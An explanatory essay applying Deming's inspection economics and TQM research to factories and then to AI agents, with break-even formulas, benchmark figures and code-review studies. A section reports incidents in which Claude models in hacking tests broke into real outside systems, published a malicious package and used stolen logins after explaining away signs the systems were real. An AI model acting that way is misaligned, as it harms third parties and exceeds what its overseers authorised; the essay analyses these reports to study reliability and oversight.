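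Other parts of TQM continued under new names. Anderson's *Avoiding the Next Big Thing* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article that describes Six Sigma, a programme of statistical projects to reduce defects, as essentially a refinement of Deming's ideas. Lean production, which Western firms adapted from Toyota, also relies on preventing defects and on constant small improvements. A factory that renames its TQM meetings "Six Sigma reviews" without changing them adds to the apparent decline of TQM.

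The US government also changed the label. Bill Clinton had started a large TQM programme as governor of Arkansas, but as president he handed management reform to a new initiative, the National Performance Review. Government Executive's *End of the Road for TQM* (1997) notes that the review was based on a book that recommended TQM, among other things. Under the old name, only 17 per cent of the federal workforce had been directly involved in quality activities.

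A useless practice can survive under another name if the new name is fashionable, so survival doesn't prove that a practice works. The Indian weaving trial is better evidence. It began in about 2008, long after the TQM boom, and the methods that reduced defects there were neither new nor fashionable.

### Success stories and latecomers

Research on management fashion gives managers good reason to distrust success stories told while a practice is popular. *Total Quality Management: Is It a Fad, Fashion, or Fit?* notes that advocates promoted TQM with a fairly small number of examples, such as Xerox, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard. The successes may have been real, but advocates chose these companies because of their results.

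Suppose 200 firms adopt a technique that raises profits by 2 per cent on average. Results vary in the familiar bell-shaped pattern, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, mostly for reasons unrelated to the technique. If magazines write only about the best 20 firms, then:

average gain in the stories = true average gain + 1.75 × standard deviation

The average in the stories is 19.5 per cent (2 + 17.5) for this technique and 17.5 per cent for a technique that does nothing. A reader could hardly tell the two apart, even with twenty more stories chosen in the same way.

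A survey that includes ordinary adopters gives a more modest picture. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Consulting*, the consultancy Arthur D. Little found that only about a third of 500 American firms thought their quality programmes had significantly improved their competitiveness. These are managers' opinions about competitiveness, not defects. Stories from the decline may instead be biased towards failure, because writers then look for prominent examples of it. The same article mentions the bankruptcy of Wallace, the Baldrige winner, and reports that Florida Power & Light had simplified its costly quality system after winning Japan's Deming Prize in 1989.

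The studies of car-industry suppliers and Spanish prize winners suggest that later adopters also gain a smaller competitive advantage than the pioneers did, although the Spanish evidence is thin. The hospital study found that later adopters are more likely to copy a standard programme than to adapt it.

But latecomers have some advantages. They can learn from other firms' mistakes, and after the boom they are more likely to find a consultant who understands quality control. The programme can still reduce their scrap and repairs, and they can check this in their defect records.

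## What theory and factory studies say about inspection itself

In chapter 15 of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming gave a rule for when a firm should inspect every item and when it should inspect none. The rule deals only with inspection, unlike the studies of whole quality programmes. A few researchers have also studied what factories spent on inspection, or what managers did with the results.

### Deming's break-even rule

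The rule applies to parts from a supplier or an earlier stage of production. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) uses *p* for the share of defective parts, *k1* for the cost of inspecting one part, and *k2* for the loss when a defective part gets through. That loss includes taking the finished product apart, repairing it and retesting it.

Suppose that inspectors catch every defective part. Inspection then costs *k1* per part. Without inspection, the firm loses *k2* on each defective part, or *p* × *k2* per part on average. It has to replace a defective part in either case, so the price of the replacement doesn't affect the choice. Inspection is cheaper when:

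k1 < p × k2, or p > k1 ÷ k2

Deming's factory example is a manufacturer that put 60 integrated circuits in each television set. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1 in 100. Only 15 circuits in 100,000 were defective, but the manufacturer tested them all. For each set, the two policies cost:

testing every circuit: 60 × $0.30 = $18.00

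testing none: 60 × 0.00015 × $30 = $0.27

In another of Deming's examples, a department store passes transactions from one area to another. Checking a transaction costs $0.25, correcting a mistake later costs $500, and 1 transaction in 1,000 contains a mistake. The break-even rate is 1 in 2,000, so the store should check every transaction even though nearly all of them are correct.

Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better of the two extremes. If the firm inspects a randomly chosen fraction *f*, its average cost per part is:

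f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2

Each extra inspection saves or loses the same amount, so it is always best to inspect either everything or nothing (*f* = 1 or 0). *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reaches the same result, under certain conditions, for a production line with several stages.

Circuit makers were in a very different position from the television manufacturer. Analog Devices had to test all its chips because about half of them failed. Testing by suppliers is part of the reason some firms can do without inspection. Only about 50 defective chips per million got past Analog Devices' tests, so a customer with the television manufacturer's costs would have had no reason to test them again.

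### When inspectors miss defects

Inspectors don't catch everything. If *d* is the detection rate, the share of defective items they catch, the firm pays for every inspection and still loses *k2* on each defect they miss:

cost with inspection = k1 + (1 − d) × p × k2

cost without inspection = p × k2

Inspection therefore pays only when:

p > k1 ÷ (d × k2)

The next table applies this to the department store, where mistakes cost $500 per 1,000 transactions if nobody checks.

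| Detection rate | Break-even mistake rate | Cost per 1,000 transactions with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 2,000 | $250 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,600 | $350 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | $500 |
| 30% | 1 in 600 | $600 |

If the checkers caught fewer than half the mistakes, the store would do better without them. But a poor check can still be worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. If each mistake cost $5,000, a check that caught only one in ten would save twice what it cost.

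False alarms raise the cost of inspection. If the checkers wrongly flagged 1 correct transaction in 100, and each false alarm cost $20 to sort out, the cost of each check would rise from $0.25 to about $0.45. The formula also assumes that inspectors are as good at catching expensive defects as cheap ones. A reviewer who finds 90 per cent of the scratches and none of the faulty brakes has a high detection rate but prevents little of the loss.

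### What the rule assumes

Deming's rule assumes that the firm tests the finished product before shipping it and that this test catches every product with a defective part. *k2* is therefore the cost of a repair inside the factory, and "no inspection" means that parts go to the production line unchecked, though finished products are still tested.

If there is no later test, *k2* has to include the harm to customers. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the formula but notes that this cost is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the firm's reputation. Deming himself had raised the same difficulty in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), where he wrote that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost because of it.

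Changing *k2* can reverse the answer. David Garvin, a Harvard Business School professor, said in an interview with Flower (1990) that the cost of a mistake rises tenfold with each further stage of production. By that rule of thumb, a bad circuit that costs $30 at one stage would cost $3,000 two stages later. The break-even rate would then fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the television manufacturer would be right to test every circuit.

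The firm also has to know *p*, and *p* has to be stable. SPC for Excel advises that even under "no inspection" a firm should inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning its results vary only as chance would predict. A sample can reveal a great deal about the other parts in its batch when defects come in bad batches, but it reveals nothing about them when every part has the same independent chance of being defective.

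A hypothetical supplier delivers batches of 1,000 parts. In 19 batches out of 20, 0.1 per cent of the parts are defective, but in the other batch 20 per cent are. Inspecting a part costs $1 and an escaped defect costs $50, so inspection saves money only when more than 2 per cent of parts are defective. The average defect rate is 1.1 per cent, so a manager who looked only at the average would inspect nothing.

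| Policy | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $548 |
| Inspect everything | $1,000 |
| Inspect 20 parts, then the rest of the batch if any of the 20 is defective | $138 |

Sampling is so much cheaper here because it directs inspection to the bad batches. With a very reliable supplier, sampling adds almost nothing. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has delivered a million parts in daily batches of 1,000, with three defects in total. Inspecting 260 parts from a batch would raise the chance that the rest had no defects only from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent. He would accept such batches without inspection. But he would treat a single new defect as a sign that the supplier's process had changed, and would then inspect every part until he was confident that the process had recovered.

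Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology for a manufacturer, applied Deming's rule to several factory cases. Inspecting everything saved money where the rule favoured it. The long-term aim was to improve each process until inspection was no longer worth its cost, but in several cases the factories had not managed this after a long time and had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely. A few chosen cases can't show how common this is, but they show that a firm can accept Deming's reasoning and still need inspection.

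Deming did not expect every process to become good enough to do without inspection. Baudin notes that Deming put a bank's calculations and paperwork among the activities where mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable". Sorting can also be a good way to make something. Manufacturers of lead shot pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the solid drops down chutes to select the round ones, and remelt the rest. Checking a drop costs almost nothing and rejected lead isn't wasted, so they have little reason to perfect the pouring.

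Deming's advice therefore depended on the defect rate, the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake. He also knew the risk of cutting inspection without improving the process. In his 1975 paper he mentions a company that "reduced" its defects by eliminating eight of its ten inspectors, and says this works until customers return the defective products with claims attached.

### Inspection to sort and inspection to learn

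An inspector sorting out defective items has to examine every item, because any that are skipped may be defective, but a firm can often learn how a process is performing from a small sample. Statistical process control developed from this second use of inspection. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, the physicist Walter Shewhart was asked in 1924 to interpret inspection data from a Western Electric telephone equipment factory. He could predict little from the old records, which led him to the idea of statistical control.

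On Shewhart's charts, a worker plots measurements from regular samples against two limits calculated from the process's own output. A point outside the limits suggests that the worker should look for a special cause, such as a faulty machine setting. Variation inside the limits usually comes from the system as a whole, and a worker who adjusts the machine after each point makes the output more variable.

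Deming describes a worker whose wheels were tested for balance in samples of three. The worker's output was stable, but a wheel occasionally failed. Deming calculated that if managers reduced the faults of the system to 75 per cent of their existing level, practically every wheel would pass. The worker could not have achieved this by taking more care, and sorting the wheels would not have removed the cause of the failures.

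The same records can serve either purpose. Deming studied a trucking company that sent drivers an identical warning letter after every mistake, such as picking up nine cartons after signing for ten. At one terminal, 150 drivers made 617 mistakes in a year, at a cost of about $31,000 in claims. He divided the drivers into three groups:

| Mistakes in the year | Drivers | Total mistakes | Share of all mistakes |
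|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 7 | 112 | 18% |
| 5 to 11 | 41 | 313 | 51% |
| 0 to 4 | 102 | 192 | 31% |

The seven drivers with the most mistakes deserved individual attention, but not necessarily blame, since their work turned out to be unusually demanding. Deming attributed the middle group's mistakes to the way the company organised the work, which only managers could change. He thought the most careful drivers might have methods worth teaching to the others. He doesn't report whether mistakes fell afterwards, so the case illustrates how to learn from inspection but doesn't measure how much a firm gains from it.

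Learning from inspection also requires trustworthy measurements. Deming argued that measurement is a process that produces figures, and that factories should bring inspection under statistical control along with their other main operations. If one inspector is stricter than another, recorded defects may rise only because the stricter one was on duty.

Ford moved much of this measurement to its suppliers. In the early 1980s, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, it required them to show that their processes were in statistical control with a capability index above 1.5, which they could do only by measuring their parts. The index compares the range of measurements the customer permits with the natural spread of the process. At 1.5, a centred process whose measurements follow a bell curve makes about seven defective parts per million, far below the break-even rate in most factories.

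Early experts on process control also saw a need for ordinary inspection. Western Electric's quality handbook says regular process checks are the way to prevent defects, but that "proper inspection" of the product is also necessary for satisfactory quality at the lowest cost. According to *Quality Management Systems*, Juran's 1951 handbook counted inspection and sampling among the unavoidable costs of quality.

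### Air conditioners in America and Japan

In 1981 and 1982, Garvin visited almost all the American factories that made room air conditioners, as well as factories in Japan. The figures below come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* (1983).

| Measure | American makers | Japanese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Median defects per 100 units on the assembly line | 63.5 | under 1 |
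| How often managers reviewed defect data | 10 times a month at the best company | daily |
| Time for a repair report to reach the factory | a month to a year | a week to a month |

A vice-president at Emerson Quiet Kool, one of the American makers, objected that companies defined defects differently, and that his company counted paint dots and crooked labels. This could explain part of the gap in assembly-line defects, but not the gap in service calls, since customers rarely call a repairer about a paint dot. The American average rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times the Japanese makers' rate.

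According to Flower, Garvin also found that exhaustive testing did not guarantee higher quality, but that the length of production runs and the way a factory handled layoffs and seniority made a big difference. This supports Deming's view that a firm can't inspect quality into a product. It is weaker evidence that testing is useless, because factories with bad processes have more reason to test.

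Suppose one factory makes 10 defective units in every 100, inspects them all, and finds and repairs 8 of the 10. Another makes 0.5 per 100 and inspects none. The first ships four times as many defective units as the second, so inspection appears to be associated with poor quality. But if the first factory stopped inspecting, it would ship five times as many defective units as it does now.

The better factories relied on defect data. Japanese managers reviewed the figures every day, so someone had to find and count the defects. Belding Products, an American maker trying to catch up, told The Christian Science Monitor that it used to "collect and file" its data on rejected units but had begun reviewing them daily. Some of the industry still inspects heavily. The air-conditioner maker GENERAL Group's *Quality Control* page describes checks on every main part before assembly and inspections throughout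 the production line. The page is one company's publicity, written decades after Garvin's visits, but it shows that a manufacturer can advertise thorough inspection as part of good quality management.

### Spending on prevention and inspection

Accountants divide the cost of quality into prevention (such as training and better design), appraisal (inspection and testing) and nonconformance (such as scrap, repairs and warranty claims). Researchers can use these categories to study inspection separately.

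Ittner, Nagar and Rajan (2001), in *An Empirical Examination of Dynamic Quality-Based Learning Models*, used detailed records of defects and quality costs from twelve plants of one Fortune 500 company to test two kinds of theory about how plants reduce defects. In one, plants learn only by spending money in reaction to problems. In the other, they learn from planned investment in quality and from ordinary production experience. The records fitted the second kind better, though some types of prevention spending helped more than others.

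This supports prevention more directly than a link between TQM and profit does, because the study examined defects themselves. But managers chose how much each plant spent, and twelve plants of a single company may not resemble other firms. Even if investment in prevention helps, it doesn't follow that a plant can safely fund it by reducing inspection.

*Exploratory evidence on the behavior of quality costs* (Ittner, 1996) followed 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies. Most of the units kept reducing their nonconformance costs while their reported spending on prevention and appraisal stayed level or fell. So firms don't always have to keep spending more on inspection to reduce failures.

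The result does not show that less inspection caused fewer failures, because the improvement may have come first. If a process improves enough that its defect rate falls below the break-even point, a manager can sensibly inspect less. We also cannot infer from the units that held their appraisal spending steady what a cut would have done.

Reported costs can also mislead in the short run. A plant that dismisses half its inspectors will find fewer bad parts, so its recorded scrap and repairs will fall at once, while warranty claims may take months to arrive. Dismissing the eight inspectors in Deming's story would have produced this pattern. The delay probably does not explain all of Ittner's findings, because the reductions continued over time and the claims should eventually have appeared in the figures.

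### What standards, awards and surveys record

ISO 9001 requires a firm to plan checks on its products and services and to complete them before release, unless someone with the authority approves an exception. The firm decides which checks it needs, so one certified manufacturer may test every unit while another tests only a sample. A researcher who has only a register of certificates can't tell the two apart.

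The Baldrige Award has no separate category for inspection, and a firm could score highly on processes and results with a great deal of inspection or very little. Winning the award therefore doesn't show that a firm inspects less.

The main surveys score broad practices and have no separate score for the amount of inspection. Powell's list includes a "zero-defects mentality", Kaynak's seven practices include process management and the collection and reporting of quality data, Sila's include information and analysis, and Douglas and Judge scored hospitals on "management by fact". If a questionnaire includes an item about checking, the answer is averaged into a score for something wider, such as process management.

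Several of these scales give a firm a higher score for collecting and using data on quality. A firm that scores well may measure its work more than its competitors do, even if it relies less on sorting. If TQM firms perform better, their measurement could be part of the reason.

Studies of TQM as a whole are therefore weak evidence for reducing inspection. Most of the successful firms whose practices researchers have described, including the Indian weaving plants, kept checking their output and used the results to correct their processes. The evidence gives firms good reason to stop using inspection as a substitute for fixing the process, but much less reason to remove a check before measuring how many defects it catches and what those defects would cost if they got through.

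## Can quality be built into the work of AI agents?

Some writers now give Deming's advice to the people who build and use AI. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an opinion essay on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, argues that AI developers are repeating the mistake of the American manufacturers who ignored Deming. These developers train a model and then look for its faults by paying people to provoke it into misbehaving, running test suites and filtering its answers. The author considers these steps necessary but says that none of them acts where the faults form.

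The author gives three reasons why relying on inspection is riskier in AI than in other industries. Developers can release a model to hundreds of millions of users within months, so they have little time to fix what they find. Users then ask for things that no tester tried. And even a model's developers can't read most of what happens inside it, whereas an inspector can see a crack in a weld. The author proposes stabilising the model's internal workings, in training and in use, so that failures never form. The author's team is developing a product called ATLAS to do this, but the essay contains no measurements of its effect.

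The third reason also counts against the remedy. If developers can't read a model's internal state well, they still have to test its behaviour to learn whether a built-in safeguard works. The essay also treats training a model on people's ratings of its answers as a form of inspection. The ratings come after the answers, but they change how the model answers next time, so this method is closer to what Deming recommended than to what he opposed. Remy Wehrung, a reader who replied in April 2026, agreed that testing alone is not enough, but pointed out that mature high-stakes industries combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight.

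Agents write more code than people can read, which gives software engineers a more practical reason to look for alternatives to inspection. In *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), also an opinion piece, the engineer Addy Osmani proposes moving most quality checks into the environment the agent works in. Some of these "quality gates" are set before the agent starts and limit what it may do. Others, such as automatic tests, give it feedback while it works or block its code from reaching users. Osmani still reads code himself and thinks people can safely skip this only when little is at stake, as with a prototype that has no users.

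Many of these gates are inspection by Deming's definition. A test that rejects faulty code sorts good from bad, and an agent that then rewrites the code is doing rework. But automatic checks use few resources and rejected code wastes only computing time, so sorting can make as much sense here as it does for lead shot. The comparison holds only for what the tests cover. Sorting shot checks its roundness, the quality that matters most, whereas a set of tests covers only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

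### How reliable agents are now

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 projects of the kind that freelancers do online, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Professionals had needed a median of 11.5 hours for each. Trained evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. Agents have since improved quickly:

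| Date | Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of those tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest figure comes from the developer's announcement of the model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, as reported in a Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Before the July test, the center added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $150 a project for Fable 5, against $50 for the other models. Part of the improvement since October therefore probably came from more checking and more money rather than from a better model.

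Even at 41.3 per cent, the agent falls short on nearly three projects in five. The index may also overstate how well agents perform, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client. Real clients often give incomplete instructions, and an agent that doesn't ask questions can do competent work on the wrong thing.

Results in programming are similar. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to add to a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1 per cent. At Fable 5.2's failure rate of 51 per cent, a check that catches every bad change is worth applying to all changes under Deming's break-even rule, unless it costs more than half as much as the harm from a bad change.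 Everyday programming tasks may be easier than those in a test designed to compare the best models, so a firm has to measure its own failure rate.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

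These are hard tasks, and agents also make mistakes on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

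Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It is better evidence that models are inconsistent. The top five models succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so their failures were mostly not due to a lack of ability. The exam doesn't test agents, but inconsistency matters more for them because their tasks have many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and it never notices a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task without error only 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20). An agent that runs tests and corrects itself as it works can do much better.

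### A rare error and a faulty setup

An average error rate is also a poor measure of the rare mistakes that do the most damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The same outside partner had built all the tests. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

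Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A manager who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 96 per cent chance of seeing none of the six. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The incidents were rare because the conditions that led to them seldom arose. Judging the model only by its average failure rate is therefore a mistake, as it is with a supplier whose defects come in occasional bad batches.

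In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, concluding that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The faulty setup and the models' behaviour therefore both contributed to the harm. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

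### Is the error rate stable?

A factory manager can inspect less once a process has a long record of few defects but, as Baudin advised, has to start again when the process changes. A firm that uses agents would have to start again often because the models change. Anthropic alone released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. A new version is usually better on average, but it may fail at different things, and the firm's records cover only the old one.

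The work also changes, since a programming agent rarely does the same task twice, and its error rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to its error rate on another. In Humanity's First Exam, questions that required looking at a picture accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. If a firm moved an agent from summarising contracts to reading engineering drawings, the agent's error rate could rise sharply even though the model was the same.

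Some agent work does resemble a production line, such as sorting thousands of similar invoices. For that kind of work, a firm can keep one version of the model and its instructions fixed and plot the errors on a Shewhart chart. It can also run a fixed set of tasks on every new version before switching. The following invented example shows how many tasks this takes. Suppose an agent fails 4 per cent of 200 reference tasks, or 8 on average. Shewhart's usual limits are three standard deviations from the average:

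upper limit = 8 + 3 × √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 16.3 failures

A new version that fails twice as often will fail 16 tasks on average, which is still within the limits, so one run of the test will miss the change more than half the time. With 2,000 tasks, the average is 80 failures and the limit is about 106, so a version that fails twice as often will almost always exceed it. A firm with enough repetitive work can collect that much data, but one that gives its agents a few dozen varied projects a month can't.

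### Can a user find and remove the cause?

A firm that uses someone else's model can change only the instructions, the tools, the agent's permissions and the material the agent works with. It can't repair the model itself the way a mechanic in the Indian weaving plants could repair a loom that produced faulty cloth.

Even the developer may not find the cause. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning it had seen and found no definitive root cause, although it had full access to the model, the training records and tools for examining the model's internal activity. A customer who sees one strange mistake has far less information to work with.

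The inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured also makes it harder to improve an agent's instructions. If an agent fails a task but would have succeeded on a second try, a manager who rewrites the instructions and tries again will see an improvement that the new instructions didn't cause. A manager who adds a rule after every mistake may also make the results more variable, like the worker who adjusts a machine after every measurement. Running the old and new instructions several times each on the same tasks would separate a real improvement from luck.

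Manufacturers couldn't rebuild their suppliers' machines either, but a customer as large as Ford could demand proof that a supplier's process was under control. Most customers of an AI developer have less bargaining power, and the tests developers publish rarely match the customer's work. Still, many causes of errors are on the user's side. In the hacking tests, the open internet connection was a fault in the setup that people could find and fix without understanding the model.

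### Many agents with the same model

A factory's machines wear out at different times, so their errors partly average out, but agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses and can fail together. Suppose a firm has 100 agents, and each makes a serious error on 1 per cent of days. If the errors are independent, the firm will have about one a day and will almost never have ten on the same day. Now suppose the errors all come from one shared weakness, triggered by a kind of input that reaches every agent on one day in a hundred. The firm will have 99 days without a serious error and then 100 errors in one day. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, a good record over the first 99 days does not make the firm any safer on the next.

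Agents' errors are probably a mix of ones that vary from run to run and ones that recur. The top models in Humanity's First Exam sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same group of questions. In one of the hacking incidents, however, four separate runs of the same test attacked the same real company because its name matched that of the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was a permitted target and almost never questioned this.

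One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can remove them all. Repairing a cracked mould prevents the same defect in every later part. Similarly, an instruction that states which systems are off limits reaches every agent at once. But a bad instruction reaches them just as quickly, so it makes sense to try a change on a few agents first.

### What a user can do in advance

Clear specifications are the easiest form of prevention, and Anthropic's experiments give some evidence that they work, at least for one model. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack significantly less often when researchers added clues to the transcripts that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was harder to influence. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its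 actions until the evidence was unambiguous. A written rule can therefore reduce errors, but it is not reliable enough when a mistake would do serious damage.

One way to make a specification precise is to write the tests before the agent starts. The person writing them has to decide what the program should do, and the agent can check its work against the tests. If the agent writes the tests afterwards, it may test for whatever its code does, including the mistakes.

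*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, illustrates how tests written by an AI agent can miss errors even in code they run. A developer rebuilt an internal web application with AI, let the agent write all the tests, and then used mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code to see whether any test fails. In one file, the tests had run every statement, which many teams would accept as full coverage. But they missed 13 of the deliberate errors because a broad test of the whole application had run the code without checking its results.

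The same developer gave the agent almost no written guidance on code quality, to see what automatic checks could achieve without it. One set of rules specified which parts of the program could depend on which others. The agent broke these rules a few times and corrected itself each time it saw the error message. Another set limited the length and complexity of the code. The developer had rewritten many of the error messages to explain how to fix the problem and to say that the agent should raise a limit only as a rare exception. The agent often raised the limit on complexity, and the developer later found that this was the one rule without such an explanation.

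As a side effect, the checks' limits on length led the agent to split the program into smaller and smaller pieces, which then had to pass long lists of values to one another. The checks also missed problems in the overall design. A change to how users choose dates had required edits to more than 40 files, and only a separate review by an AI model explained why. This is one person's experience with one application and no comparison group, so it shows how automatic checks can help and fail, but not how much they reduce errors in general.

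Restricted permissions limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, whereas the other measures make the agent more accurate. An agent that can read a database but not change it will misread records as often as before, but it can't delete them. Clear specifications lower the defect rate, and permissions lower the loss from each defect. Under Deming's rule, either change reduces the amount of inspection worth paying for. Osmani wants agents to work where they can "fail without doing much damage". But someone has to set the permissions up correctly, and in the hacking tests the restriction existed only in the instructions. A firm should therefore check that a blocked connection is actually blocked, which takes one inspection of the setup rather than one for every piece of work.

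Users can also pay for more computing time per task, but this has limits. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode at its "high" setting and $44.70 at its maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with picture questions, which caused most of the errors, than with text and symbols.

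When agents produce changes faster than the checks can handle, Osmani sees three options: add more checking capacity, slow the agents down, or accept lower quality. Repenning and Sterman's research on factories suggests that managers under pressure will be tempted to choose the last.

### What only the developer can do

Only a developer can change the model's general tendencies, and training is the closest equivalent to improving the machine that makes the product. In Anthropic's recreation of the most serious incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the harmful behaviours under test about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

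The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so this comparison can't show which change was responsible. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added more training exercises designed to improve a model's conduct, and biased reasoning became less common on a test that the training had not included. Anthropic thinks such training may explain some of the improvement. It is also cautious about the 30 per cent figure, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the situation was a simulation.

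Training has the same weakness as Deming's approach in the factory, because people have to find a fault before they can remove it. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It has now added one to its tests, and expects that other gaps remain.

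## Does reviewing the work of AI agents catch the errors?

Agents still make errors despite clear instructions, restricted permissions and better training. Whether reviewing their work is worthwhile depends partly on how many of these errors reviewers catch, and most of the evidence on this is about code. On sites such as GitHub, people and agents submit each change as a "pull request", and anyone can see who reviewed it, whether the project accepted it and whether someone had to fix it later.

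### Agents' code in public projects

Public projects accept most of the changes that agents submit. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) puts the rate at 83.8 per cent, compared with 91.0 per cent for changes written by people. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 717 cases by hand and found that the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7 per cent of the rejections. About as many changes were rejected for reasons to do with the project's workflow, and the rest for no visible reason, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer caught an error.

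An accepted change may have had no reviewer. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted agent changes without human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, roughly the rate for people's changes. In 40 per cent of cases, though, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

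Takerngsaksiri and her co-authors also found that 3.68 per cent of agents' changes needed a fix within 30 days of acceptance, compared with 2.34 per cent of people's changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted how often projects reversed a change within 90 days and found that agents differed more from one another than from people. Projects reversed 11.5 per cent of people's changes, 6.1 per cent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 per cent of those by Cognition's Devin. Three other agents did not differ significantly from people. Developers may give some agents easier work, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that projects also reverse changes for reasons other than defects, such as a redesign.

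Both studies use code from 2025 or just before, so today's agents may do better or worse. Neither can show how many errors the reviews caught, because both count only problems that someone noticed later. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are.

### How many errors people find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers working without help found a median of 50 per cent of the flaws. Most were problems such as duplicated code or misleading comments, and a minority were functional bugs, so the detection rate for serious bugs could be different.

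Other reviews in the experiment began with a list of comments from GPT-4, which had found 42 per cent of the flaws on average. These reviews also found a median of 50 per cent. The developers looked mainly at the code the AI had commented on, added little of their own, and saved no time. When the researchers supplied a list of all the planted flaws and said that an AI had written it, developers usually reported every one. A better AI reviewer would probably raise the number of flaws found, but people who read its comments first may still overlook flaws it missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people review the code before they see the AI's comments.

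*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written a revision had no detectable effect.

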